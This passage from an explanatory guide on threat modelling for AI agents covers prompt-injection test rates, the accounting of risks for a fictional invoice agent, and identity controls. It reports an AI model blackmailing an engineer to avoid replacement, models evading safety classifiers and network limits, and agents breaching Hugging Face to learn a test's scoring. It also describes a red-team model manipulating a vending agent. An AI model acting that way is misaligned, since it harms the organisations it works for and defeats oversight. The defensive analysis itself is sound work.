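Dziemian and colleagues regard their attack success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because participants had knowledge that real attackers seldom have. They could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. The rates therefore don't estimate how often real agents fall victim. A patient attacker who could adapt over several turns might do better. Throughout the competition, the number of successes also rose roughly in line with the number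 of attempts, for weak and strong models alike.

Models from different vendors can be vulnerable to the same attacks, which complicates the advice to have them check one another. Dziemian and colleagues found that 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. A second vendor's model may therefore add little protection if it is weaker than the first. A stronger one still helps against crude attacks, but probably not against an attacker who was good enough to beat it already.

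More recent models do better, though most of the published figures come from their developers. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results on an indirect-injection benchmark for models released up to July. The other figures below come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), VentureBeat, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the newest result, but it deserves less weight because it appeared on a small news site.

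| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, indirect | 0.2% on one attempt; 2.0% within 15 | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, indirect | 0.5% on one attempt; 5.5% within 15 | Schneier |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan benchmark, indirect | 16.5% within 15 | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, indirect | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier |
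| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests, indirect | 3.77% on average | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacker, direct | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, attacker that adapts | 7.03% on one attempt; 2.09% with added safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's tests, indirect | 2.87% | Cross |

The choice of test matters at least as much as the choice of model. A single attack attempt on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time on the general benchmark and 7.03% of the time, or 14 times as often, in a coding environment where the attacker adapted. GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost invulnerable if judged only by the figure for direct attacks. A supplier's single figure for resistance to injection is of little use to a buyer unless the buyer's agent does the same kind of work as the agent tested,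 reads the same kind of material and faces an attacker with a similar number of tries.

The benchmark figures also suggest that some scenarios resist almost every attempt while others are fairly vulnerable. If each attempt on Claude Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time (1 − 0.998¹⁵), but the measured rate is 2.0%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same calculation gives 7.2%, and the measured rate is 5.5%. The published rates are rounded, but both measured rates are lower than the calculated ones. If scenarios do vary this way, an organisation gains more by finding out which of its own set-ups are vulnerable than by comparing averages.

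The zero for browsing is impressive, particularly since VentureBeat's headline gives 31% for Anthropic's browser agent before safeguards engaged. But it comes from 129 scenarios that are not a random sample of what an agent meets on the web. Even if they were, no successful attacks in 129 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios.

All of these rates also depend on who is attacking, and attackers are improving. OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red to find injection weaknesses in its other models. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the arena used by Dziemian and colleagues, while human attackers succeeded in only a small share of the same scenarios. OpenAI also tested it on a working agent that ran a vending machine in its office,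 and GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of one item to $0.50, list an expensive new item at the same price and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally and trains later models on its attacks, which is probably one reason GPT-5.6 Sol does so well on direct attacks. If a criminal group had a comparable tool, the success rates from human competitions would underestimate the risk.

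Human attackers also tend to succeed more often when they spread an attack over several turns. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models and found success rates of 2.19% to 64.91% for single messages and 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks, depending on the model. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 as 3.6% and 16.2%. Three Amazon models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single messages. Cisco tested the models without the harness and permissions of a working agent, so the results apply mainly to agents that chat with the public. Testing such agents only with single messages can badly understate the risk.

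Much less is known about how often people attack deployed agents. Cross mentions EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an injection extract data without the user doing anything. The flaw shows that the danger extends to widely used products, but not how many users have been attacked.

### Action against instructions

Evidence for the harshest assumption, that an AI system may be hostile, comes largely from experiments designed to provoke hostile behaviour. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of stress tests in simulated companies. The researchers gave models control of an email account, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025). Under enough pressure, leading models took harmful actions to achieve their goals or to keep themselves in operation. Anthropic tested 16 models and emphasised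 that other developers' models also behaved this way, according to Willison in a piece also titled *Agentic Misalignment*.

Willison also quotes a scenario from the Claude Opus 4 documentation that preceded this research. The model had access to emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. Anthropic reported that the model would "often" attempt to blackmail the engineer in such scenarios.

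The scenario can be criticised as contrived, because few inboxes contain both a plan to switch off the agent that reads them and an embarrassing secret about the person in charge of that plan. The scenario was written to include both, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction might respond by continuing the story. "Often" therefore describes how the model behaved in that set-up, and the result is almost no guide to how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone.

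But a stress test can be useful without being typical. A high-speed crash test shows what happens to passengers in a crash, even though it can't predict how many cars will crash. The Anthropic experiments show that instructions and training did not reliably prevent harmful acts under pressure in models available in 2025. The conditions in the experiments are also less unusual when taken separately. Executives' mailboxes contain secrets, companies discuss replacing their software by email, and an agent may receive a goal that conflicts with what its managers want next. These results are a reason to include the third assumption in the threat model for an agent that can read such a mailbox and send messages without approval, but they can't be used to estimate how likely that assumption is to hold.

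Results from everyday work with a later model are milder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports that in monitored use inside the company, the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to access a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model responses). Anthropic judged that these attempts served the user's task and not an independent goal, and it found no malicious actions or evasion of oversight. It also rates Opus 5 as its best-behaved model to date on its own automated audit.

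The developer reported these findings itself, and they include only the behaviour its monitoring caught. They are still the closest available estimate of how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary work, and they describe behaviour similar to that in the gym and Medicare cases. Even at a rate below one in 10,000 completions, a company whose agents produce a million completions a month could see up to 100 such attempts. The rate per task must be higher than the rate per completion, because a long task takes many completions. Rates can also be much higher when a test offers an opportunity to attack and reduces the safeguards. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated third parties in 29.2% of runs under these conditions.

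The largest incident of 2026 also began in a test with reduced safeguards. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their cyber skills broke into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

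METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's defences failed both to keep the agents apart and to keep them inside the test. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

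The incident is hard to classify because the agents were apparently trying to do well in the test, yet they exceeded any authority they had, on a scale that would count as a serious crime if people did it. An investigator could classify it as overreach. For planning, it belongs with the third assumption, because no measure that relied on the agents' cooperation would have worked. The agents had reduced safeguards, so the incident is a poor guide to how a commercial product would ordinarily behave. But the victim was a real company that had not agreed to take part, so an organisation with systems connected to the internet can no longer treat risky tests as somebody else's concern.

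Copies of an agent tend to fail together, as noted earlier, but around 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join. Some may never have had the chance, but even agents in the same test do not seem to all behave alike. This variation offers defenders little reassurance, because the 700 agents that did join were enough.

### A survey of security chiefs

Surveys may offer a view across many ordinary organisations, which incidents and tests lack. Trellix, which sells security software, surveyed 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* reports that 95% of the companies had linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the previous 12 months. Among the 587 companies with any insider incident, AI or autonomous systems accounted for 28% of incidents on average. Careless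 or accidental acts by employees and other trusted users accounted for 43%, and deliberate abuse by such users for 29%.

The 95% is a poor measure of danger. As Help Net Security points out, it counts any linked incident and doesn't measure how many were serious. "Linked" could mean that an agent destroyed a database or only that one was running on the affected machine. The wording also includes autonomous systems other than AI agents.

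The 28% figure averages each company's share, so a firm with two minor incidents may count as much as a firm with 200. Companies may also have classified mixed cases differently. If an employee gives an agent a careless instruction and the agent deletes the wrong files, one company might blame the employee and another the agent. Many respondents were probably estimating, since 63% said they could not see well enough how their employees used AI tools. Trellix also benefits if its customers worry about insiders.

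Respondents estimated that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours. The Medicare intrusion went unrecognised for weeks, and the estimate cannot include incidents that nobody has noticed.

The survey is better evidence of what security chiefs think than of what agents do. About 78% already include AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk, which suggests that the broad, access-based definition is becoming the usual one in practice. Even on Trellix's figures, people cause most insider incidents, so an organisation would be wrong to move its whole budget from staff to agents.

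### How likely each failure looks

An organisation that runs many agents with real permissions should expect error and overreach in any given year. Most cases will probably be minor and easy to trace, like the one at the gym. No general rate exists, because nobody publishes how many tasks agents complete. Anthropic's figure covers only one developer's internal work and certain kinds of overreach.

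For manipulation, the expected number of successful attacks is the number of hostile texts that reach the agent multiplied by the chance that each one works. Tests give a rough estimate of that chance, but not of the number of hostile texts. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 emails from outsiders each month and one in 1,000 contains an injection, a proportion invented here because the real one is unknown. That makes ten attacks a month. If 0.2% of attacks work, one would succeed about every four years, and if 7.03% work, one would succeed about every six weeks. Both rates come from tests of models released in 2026. The calculation also assumes that the attacks are unrelated. Against an attacker who keeps trying, it is safer to assume that one attempt will eventually work.

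There is no usable estimate of how often agents pursue their own ends against the organisation. The 2025 experiments deliberately produced this behaviour, and the 2026 incidents look more like agents taking their tasks too far. On this evidence, it is the least likely of the three failures in ordinary use. It could also be the hardest to detect, since the gym's agent messaged its owner about what it had done, and an agent that hides its actions will not. An organisation should therefore decide whether to plan for it by considering the worst the agent could do with its access, rather than waiting for a reliable rate.

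## Mapping the system and listing what could go wrong

The chosen assumption sets how badly an agent might behave, but the harm it could do depends on the system around it. Engineers commonly divide threat modelling into four questions from the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*: what they are building, what can go wrong with it, what they will do about that, and whether they have done it well enough. *Agentic AI* (2025), published by OWASP, a non-profit foundation that provides free guidance on software security, applies these questions to agents. Answering the first two questions requires a map of the system and a list of threats.

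Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. Each working day the agent reads 400 emails from suppliers and releases 250 payments, which average £4,000. It can also change the bank details the company holds for each supplier. The company and its figures are fictional.

### Drawing the map

The engineer begins by listing what the company, or anyone else, could lose. Money comes first, since about £1 million leaves the account each day. The file of suppliers' bank details matters almost as much, because anyone who can change it can redirect payments. Other assets are easier to overlook: the prices and contract terms in the emails, the ability to pay on time, the records an investigator would need to reconstruct a payment, and the keys the agent uses to log in to other systems. Just as the gym's agent harmed a stranger on a waiting list, this agent could harm a supplier,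 who may go unpaid if the money goes to a thief.

The next step is to trace the data from its arrival to whatever happens because of it. For one invoice, the flow might look like this:

1. A supplier's email arrives in the accounts mailbox. An invoice reader, bought from another company, turns the attached PDF into text.
2. The harness passes the email and the invoice to the model, along with the agent's standing instructions, the supplier's record from the finance system and notes the agent saved on earlier days.
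3. A purchasing agent, which another department runs, reports whether the goods have arrived.
4. The model returns a tool call to record the invoice, change the supplier's details, release a payment or reply to the email.
5. The finance system carries out the call and, for a payment, sends an order to the bank.
6. The agent saves a note for later sessions and adds a line to the accounts manager's daily summary.

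The engineer then marks the trust boundaries. The email crosses one when it enters the model's input, because anyone can write to the mailbox. The invoice reader's output and the purchasing agent's report each cross another. The model's tool call crosses one when it reaches the finance system, where text becomes action. The payment order crosses one at the bank, after which the company may not get its money back, and the daily summary crosses one when the manager relies on it. The agent's own notes are the easiest to miss because they look like internal data, but a note may repeat a claim from a stranger's email.

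The engineer records what each tool can do, which may be much more than the agent uses it for. The mailbox tool, for instance, can probably send email to any address, not only to suppliers. The record should also show which account each tool runs under, when its credentials expire and who else uses them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario that shows what can happen without such a record. A company adds a third-party scheduling component to an agent that sorts customer support tickets, and gives it broad access without a thorough review. An attacker takes over the component and uses permissions that the system checked only at start-up to reach account-management functions. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. An engineer looking only for tools that handle money would have had no reason to examine the scheduling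 component.

Tools also need checking in combination. OWASP warns that an agent can bypass restrictions on individual tools by chaining them, for example by fetching sensitive data with one and putting it in a visible reply with another. The simplest precaution at this stage is to list every pair in which one tool reads confidential data and the other sends data out.

Once the map is complete, the engineer asks at each boundary what an erring, a manipulated and a hostile agent could do. In the notes, an erring agent might wrongly record that a supplier bills in euros, and repeat the mistake for months. A manipulated agent might save a fraudster's statement that "the new account was confirmed by phone" as though somebody had checked it. A hostile agent could leave its later sessions instructions that no manager has approved. At the boundary with the finance system, an erring invoice agent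 could make a duplicate payment, a manipulated one could redirect a payment, and a hostile one could split a payment.

Seven boundaries and three assumptions give 21 questions, several of which will have uninteresting answers. A small team can get through them in a day, provided that someone from accounts attends, because an engineer may know how the finance system's interface works but not that suppliers often change banks in April.

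### What STRIDE covers

Most security engineers already have a checklist for this stage. STRIDE, which originated at Microsoft, is named after six kinds of threat, and the engineer considers each one for every component and data flow on the map. It applies fairly easily to the invoice agent.

| Threat | Meaning | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A fraudster writes as a supplier, or a thief uses the agent's key |
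| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An email plants a false note in the agent's memory |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can settle the matter | The finance system records that the agent changed an account number, but not which email led to the change |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to someone with no right to it | The agent quotes one supplier's prices to another |
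| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Thousands of long emails delay the day's payments |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A supplier entitled only to send invoices gets the agent to change another supplier's details |

Much prompt injection falls under STRIDE's last category, elevation of privilege, because the attacker uses the agent's access rights. But OWASP considers STRIDE too focused on traditional software flaws to use on AI systems without expanding it. Four kinds of harm are easy to miss with STRIDE.

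STRIDE has no natural category for harm without an attacker. An agent that pays an invoice twice has used its own access to do its job badly, without impersonating anyone or gaining any rights. The same is true of the agent that splits a payment to meet a target.

Harm can also come from a series of actions that are each permitted. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, treats this as one of the main differences between agents and plain language models. The invoice agent is allowed to read a contract, summarise it and answer an email, and those three actions are enough to cause a leak. An engineer who examines the flows one at a time could approve all three and miss the leak.

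STRIDE also handles timing poorly. It correctly classes a false note in memory as tampering, but the category doesn't prompt the engineer to ask when the note will take effect. Chu's survey sorts 116 papers on agent security by the part of the system they concern and by how long an attack takes to work, from a single model response to several sessions or longer. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that develop across sessions, yet one memory attack it cites planted its text 98.2% of the time using only ordinary queries. The survey's counts are approximate, because Chu was the only person classifying the papers and the search left out most industry reports. Still, a supplier's score for resisting prompt injection is probably weak evidence that an agent's memory is secure.

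Finally, a person may carry out the harmful action. OWASP describes an office assistant, hijacked through a hidden instruction, that shows its user an attacker's bank details in place of a real supplier's. The user then makes the transfer. Removing the assistant's access to the payment system would not have prevented the transfer, because the assistant never used that system.

Despite these gaps, an engineer can keep STRIDE and add four questions: what could go wrong even if nobody attacks, what the agent's permitted actions could do in combination, what might take effect later, and what a person might do because they trust what the agent says.

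### Lists made for agents

Several organisations have published lists of threats to agents, or guidance on how to find them. They overlap heavily, but they suit different jobs.

The most detailed of OWASP's lists describes 17 threats, from memory poisoning to a compromised supply chain, and suggests defences for each. OWASP groups the threats under questions about the system, starting with whether the agent decides its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory, so an engineer can skip threats that do not apply. One of its worked examples, an agent that processes employees' expense claims, is close enough to the invoice agent to be worth copying from. One threat in the example is an attacker who triggers thousands of trivial approval requests so that tired reviewers also approve a large fraud.

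The examples are less helpful for identifying harm that occurs without an attacker. OWASP defines "misaligned and deceptive behaviors" as arising without direct malicious input, but an attacker causes them in both the expense-claims and office-assistant examples. An engineer who copied those entries would have no entry for an agent that splits payments unprompted.

OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), developed with more than 100 experts, is a shorter list. Its ten entries are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory and context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* reproduces the list within an AI governance framework for financial firms, which suggests that the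 list is becoming a shared vocabulary.

The ten entries in OWASP's list are connected. Straiker's *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI*, a blog post from a company that sells security for agents, describes a chain in which a hijacked goal leads to tool misuse and then to cascading failures, which people overlook because they trust the agent's confident output. An engineer who scored these four risks separately would count the same incident four times.

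OWASP refers readers who want a fuller method to MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. MAESTRO extends STRIDE by examining an agent system in seven layers, and Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape* counts 39 threats across them. OWASP did not follow MAESTRO in its own list, partly because OWASP thinks formal methods can put newcomers off. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The Five Eyes agencies recommend both ATLAS and OWASP's work for threat modelling.

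The agencies' own guidance sorts risks into five categories:

- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals or imitates its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the builders made unsafe choices, such as checking permissions only once.
- **Behaviour:** the agent takes shortcuts, misreads its task, deceives people or follows an attacker.
- **Structure:** harm arises from the connections among agents and tools. In the agencies' scenario, agents keep replanning and handing vague tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some then produce false outputs, which others accept.
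- **Accountability:** nobody can tell what caused an action. When several agents jointly approve a payment that turns out to be wrong, fragmented logs may not show which of them made the error.

These categories are broad, but they give error and misbehaviour as much weight as attack. They also help a company decide who should handle each risk. The team that manages logins can handle most privilege risks, while auditors have an obvious interest in accountability. Structural risks are more likely to have no owner, since each team may look after only its own agent.

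The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* is most useful for mapping the system. It advises system owners to assess risk by mapping an agent's workflow and looking for points an attacker could exploit. The agency finalised the guidance on 17 June 2026 after a public consultation the year before, and its measures are voluntary, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

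NIST, the US standards institute, has the least to offer so far. It plans a series of control overlays, which its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as fully specified sets of security controls adapted from a general baseline. An overlay for agents would therefore help a company choose controls after listing its threats. In the concept paper, released in August 2025, NIST proposed covering five uses, including systems with one agent and systems with several.

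NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still described both agent overlays as proposals when it was last updated on 20 October 2026. The page's only outline was a January discussion draft for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications but does not act on them. The October update mainly changed the project's name, because an executive order now requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

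| Source | Best use | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's 17 threats | Checking a draft threat model for omissions | Weak examples of harm without an attacker |
| OWASP's Top 10 | Briefing managers and questioning suppliers | Entries overlap and are too broad to show where a control belongs |
| MAESTRO | Large systems with several agents | Takes longer to learn |
| MITRE ATLAS | Planning attack tests and alerts | Ordinary error needs separate treatment |
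| Five Eyes categories | Dividing responsibility among teams | One incident often spans several categories |
| Singapore's addendum | Mapping the workflow | The company must decide which measures apply to it |
| NIST's overlays | Choosing controls, once they exist | No overlay for agents yet |

A small company does not need all of these. It will probably find most of the important threats by mapping its own system, then applying STRIDE with the four added questions, and finally checking against OWASP's 17 threats. The order matters because a team that starts from a published list tends to look for the threats on it, and no published list covers the company's own invoice reader.

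### Ten threats to the invoice agent

A list of threats is hard to act on until somebody ranks the threats. The usual method is to estimate how many times a year each event would happen and multiply that by the loss per event.

The agent reads 400 emails on each of 250 working days, or 100,000 a year. Suppose one in 10,000 contains hidden instructions and 5% of those attacks succeed. The company would then face an average of ten attacks and 0.5 successes a year. If each success costs £200,000, because the company keeps paying the wrong account until the supplier complains, the expected loss from hidden instructions is £100,000 a year. The same method gives the expected loss for the other rows.

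| Threat | Where it enters | Agent's role | Events a year | Loss per event | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions make the agent change a supplier's bank details | Supplier's email | Manipulated | 0.5 | £200,000 | £100,000 |
| A fraudster poses as a supplier and openly asks for new bank details | Supplier's email | Manipulated | 0.4 | £200,000 | £80,000 |
| A thief redirects payments with the agent's stolen key | Finance system | None | 0.05 | £1,000,000 | £50,000 |
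| An email plants a false note about bank details, which the agent acts on weeks later | Memory | Manipulated | 0.1 | £400,000 | £40,000 |
| A compromised invoice reader substitutes account numbers, and the agent updates its records to match | Invoice reader | Manipulated | 0.02 | £1,500,000 | £30,000 |
| The agent pays twice or pays the wrong amount | Finance system | Erring | 25 | £800 | £20,000 |
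| The agent splits payments to stay under an approval limit | Finance system | Hostile | 0.2 | £50,000 | £10,000 |
| The purchasing agent wrongly confirms a delivery, and the invoice agent pays for missing goods | Purchasing agent | Erring or manipulated | 0.5 | £15,000 | £7,500 |
| The agent reveals one supplier's prices to another | Outgoing email | Erring or manipulated | 1 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
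| A flood of long emails delays a day's payments | Supplier's email | Overloaded | 0.5 | £4,000 | £2,000 |

The false note costs twice as much as a direct attack because it can cause the damage again after somebody corrects the supplier's record. The loss from a duplicate payment is only £800 because most suppliers return the money.

The first five threats have different sources, but all of them take money by changing a supplier's bank details. Together they make up £300,000 of the £344,500 total, or 87%. Different estimates would change that percentage, but all five attacks would still depend on the permission to change those details. An engineer who had listed them only by type of attack might have bought a separate defence for each. The map shows that they share this step, so the company can start with the controls on it.

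The ranking depends on what the company fears most. The compromised invoice reader ranks fifth by expected loss but first by the size of a single loss, with the stolen key second. A large manufacturer could reasonably rank by expected loss, while a small one that could not survive losing £1 million in a day should rank by the size of a single loss.

The table omits poor records, although STRIDE and the Five Eyes categories both include them. Poor records seldom cause a loss on their own, so an engineer who ranks threats only by their separate losses will put them last. But they make the other losses larger, because the company takes longer to discover which suppliers it has stopped paying and why.

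The estimates also differ greatly in quality. At 25 a year, payment errors would turn up about twice a month, so a trial of the agent would soon give a better figure. A trial would reveal almost nothing about hidden instructions, the largest threat on the list. At 0.5 successes a year, a three-month trial has about an 88% chance of containing none, so a clean trial should not reassure anyone about that threat. The figure for split payments is the hardest to defend. A better guide is the most that a hostile agent could take with its present access, which here is about £1 million a day until somebody stops it.

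### How far to trust the £100,000

Of the three inputs to the main calculation, only the number of emails is close to a fact. The 5% success rate is within the range measured in tests of recent models, but that range is wide. The share of emails with hidden instructions is a guess, and one in 1,000 would be as easy to defend as one in 10,000. The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time and then all three together.

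| Assumption | Successes a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.5 | £100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 emails is hostile | 0.05 | £10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 emails is hostile | 5 | £1,000,000 |
| 0.5% of attacks succeed | 0.05 | £10,000 |
| 20% of attacks succeed | 2 | £400,000 |
| Each success costs £50,000 | 0.5 | £25,000 |
| Each success costs £500,000 | 0.5 | £250,000 |
| All three low | 0.005 | £250 |
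| All three high | 20 | £10,000,000 |

The highest result is 40,000 times the lowest. All three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but changing just one moves the answer from £10,000 to £1 million. A company that presented £100,000 to its board without the range would be overstating what it knows.

The estimate can still support a decision, because the company often needs to know only whether the loss exceeds the cost of preventing it. Suppose a control costs £30,000 a year and would stop 90% of these thefts. With the other inputs unchanged, it pays for itself if more than one email in 30,000 is hostile. The company should therefore buy it whether the true share is one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. If the control also stops the openly fraudulent requests, it is worth buying at a lower share.

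The table also shows what is worth investigating. The estimates for the share of hostile emails span a factor of 100, those for the success rate a factor of 40, and those for the cost of each successful attack a factor of ten. The company could search a few months of old email for hidden text, which would take little work but find only the tricks it knew to look for. Testers could attack a copy of the agent to narrow the range for the success rate. The finance team can estimate the cost of a successful attack from how long suppliers usually wait before they complain about a missing payment.

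An average also hides how uneven the losses would be. If the ten yearly attacks are independent, the company has about a 61% chance of losing nothing in a given year and a 9% chance of two or more thefts. But attackers reuse what works, so if all ten emails come from one gang using the same text, perhaps all of them succeed or none do. At a 5% success rate, the expected loss is still £100,000, but it now comes from a one-in-20 chance of losing £2 million. The company may prefer to plan for that case.

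### Mistakes that leave threats off the list

A common mistake is to include the model in the threat analysis but leave out its tools. A team that does this considers whether someone could inject instructions, then buys a model that is more resistant to them. This helps, but a stolen key or an openly fraudulent request may be as dangerous as before. Chu argues that a control in one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another, so a filter on incoming email would not detect a compromised invoice reader. The argument covers only detection, and a daily cap on payments would still limit the loss.

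Tools can create risks before an agent uses them. The Five Eyes agencies note that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones. Tool descriptions therefore belong on the map as inputs, at least where the agent can find new tools for itself.

Teams also forget to map the agent's memory, because it does not appear in a diagram of a single request. In OWASP's expense-claims example, an attacker repeatedly submits slightly altered fraudulent claims. The agent flags them at first but later approves them, because what it has stored now makes them look normal. No single claim would look like an attack on memory, so the engineer has to trace what the agent keeps from one claim to the next, who can influence it and whether anybody ever deletes it.

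Teams can easily leave other agents out of a threat model when a different department owns them. The invoice agent's team might treat the purchasing agent's delivery reports as internal facts, although that agent reads emails from couriers. A threat model should name the systems that depend on the agent as well as those it depends on. In the agencies' procurement scenario, other agents gradually came to rely on the procurement agent's output after the company had reviewed its permissions. Its mistakes could then do more damage even if its own code and access had not changed.

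The last mistake is to treat the list as finished. OWASP published its detailed list in February 2025 with 15 threats, by Tech Jacks Solutions' count, and had 17 by December. A company's own system may change faster than that. A new tool, a wider permission, a different model or another agent that starts using the output can create a route that nobody has examined. An incident or near miss should also prompt a review, because it tests the estimates against actual events. If the invoice agent's owners expected one theft every two years and found three in the first six months, they should replace the estimate before choosing which defence to buy next.

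## Restricting the agent's identity and access

Five of the ten threats to the invoice agent depend on its right to change suppliers' bank details. A company can remove that right only if it knows what the agent is allowed to do and can change the agent's access without changing anyone else's. Often it can't, because the agent logs in as an employee or shares a key with other software.

### Why each agent needs its own identity

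The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to make each agent a distinct principal, an actor with its own identity and cryptographic keys or certificates. The organisation should keep a register of approved agents, tie each identity to a role, and regularly check the register against the agents that are running. Its systems should refuse any agent or key missing from the register.

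An entry for the invoice agent might record its purpose, model version and permissions, the expiry dates of its keys, and the other agents that use its output. The agent also needs an owner, a named person who decides what access it keeps and can switch it off. Without an owner, an agent is likely to keep running after it is no longer needed, because nobody is sure what would stop working without it.

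TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* retells a case from a 2026 conference talk by Rob Juncker, chief product officer at the security company Mimecast. An employee built an agent to gather research and gave it their login. The agent went through the organisation's entire OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, and copied the data to a cloud storage account. After the employee left, the security team never disabled the login, and the agent kept running until security tools detected an unusual number of automated requests. The article doesn't name the company, and Juncker's employer sells security products, so the case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

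A register would not have caught that agent, because it appeared in every other system as the employee. Borrowing an account causes other problems. The company can't easily give the agent less access than the employee has, or cut the agent off without locking the employee out. A shared key causes similar trouble. If one of five agents leaks the key they all use, the company must either stop all five or leave whoever obtained the key with access.

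Some basic questions about agent identity remain unsettled. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks what information an agent's identity must include, whether that identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a demonstration project. Companies need not wait for the result, since most login systems can already give an agent a separate account.

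### One payment, from login to revocation

Many of the mechanisms for restricting an agent's access come from OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets one application use another on someone's behalf with a token instead of their password.

Suppose a clerk in accounts asks the invoice agent to pay a packaging supplier's invoice for £3,900. A careful set-up would handle the request like this:

1. The clerk has already logged in. The agent proves its own identity to the company's authorisation server, the software that issues tokens, using a private key that no other agent has.
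2. The agent asks for delegated authority, which is permission to act for the clerk. It presents the clerk's token along with its own credential, and the server issues a new token that carries both identities in separate fields.
3. The model returns a tool call to pay the invoice. Before the call runs, a policy service checks whether this clerk and this agent may make this payment now.
4. The server issues a credential that works only for this invoice and this amount, and that expires after five minutes.
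5. The finance system checks the credential, makes the payment, and records the clerk, the agent and the invoice.
6. The credential stops working once the agent has used it. If the clerk leaves or the agent misbehaves, the server revokes their tokens and refuses to issue more.

The exchange in step 2 is called an on-behalf-of flow. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that when developers use OAuth for agents without such changes, the agent ends up either replaying the user's own token or using a permanent key with overly broad access. Both destroy accountability. If the agent replayed the clerk's token, the finance system would record that the clerk made the payment, and an investigator could not tell whether a person or a program had done it. With both identities in the token, as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends, the record shows both the clerk and the agent from the first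 step, though it still does not show whether the clerk understood what the agent was about to do.

The harness should hold these tokens and keep them out of the text it sends to the model. A model can't reveal a credential it has never received, even if an email persuades it to try. The user's consent should also bypass the agent. In one existing flow, the server sends its question straight to the user's phone, so the agent never handles the answer and can't forge it.

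### The overlap rule

The policy service in step 3 needs a rule for deciding. A good one is that an agent's effective rights are the overlap of the user's rights (U), the agent's own rights (A) and the needs of the task (T):

effective rights = U ∩ A ∩ T

An action goes ahead only if it belongs to all three sets. This rule combines least privilege with a condition from *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard. Under that condition, a person or agent must never delegate permissions they don't have.

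Here is how it would work for the update agent from the firewall-log scenario, assuming that ordinary staff may request patches for their own laptops:

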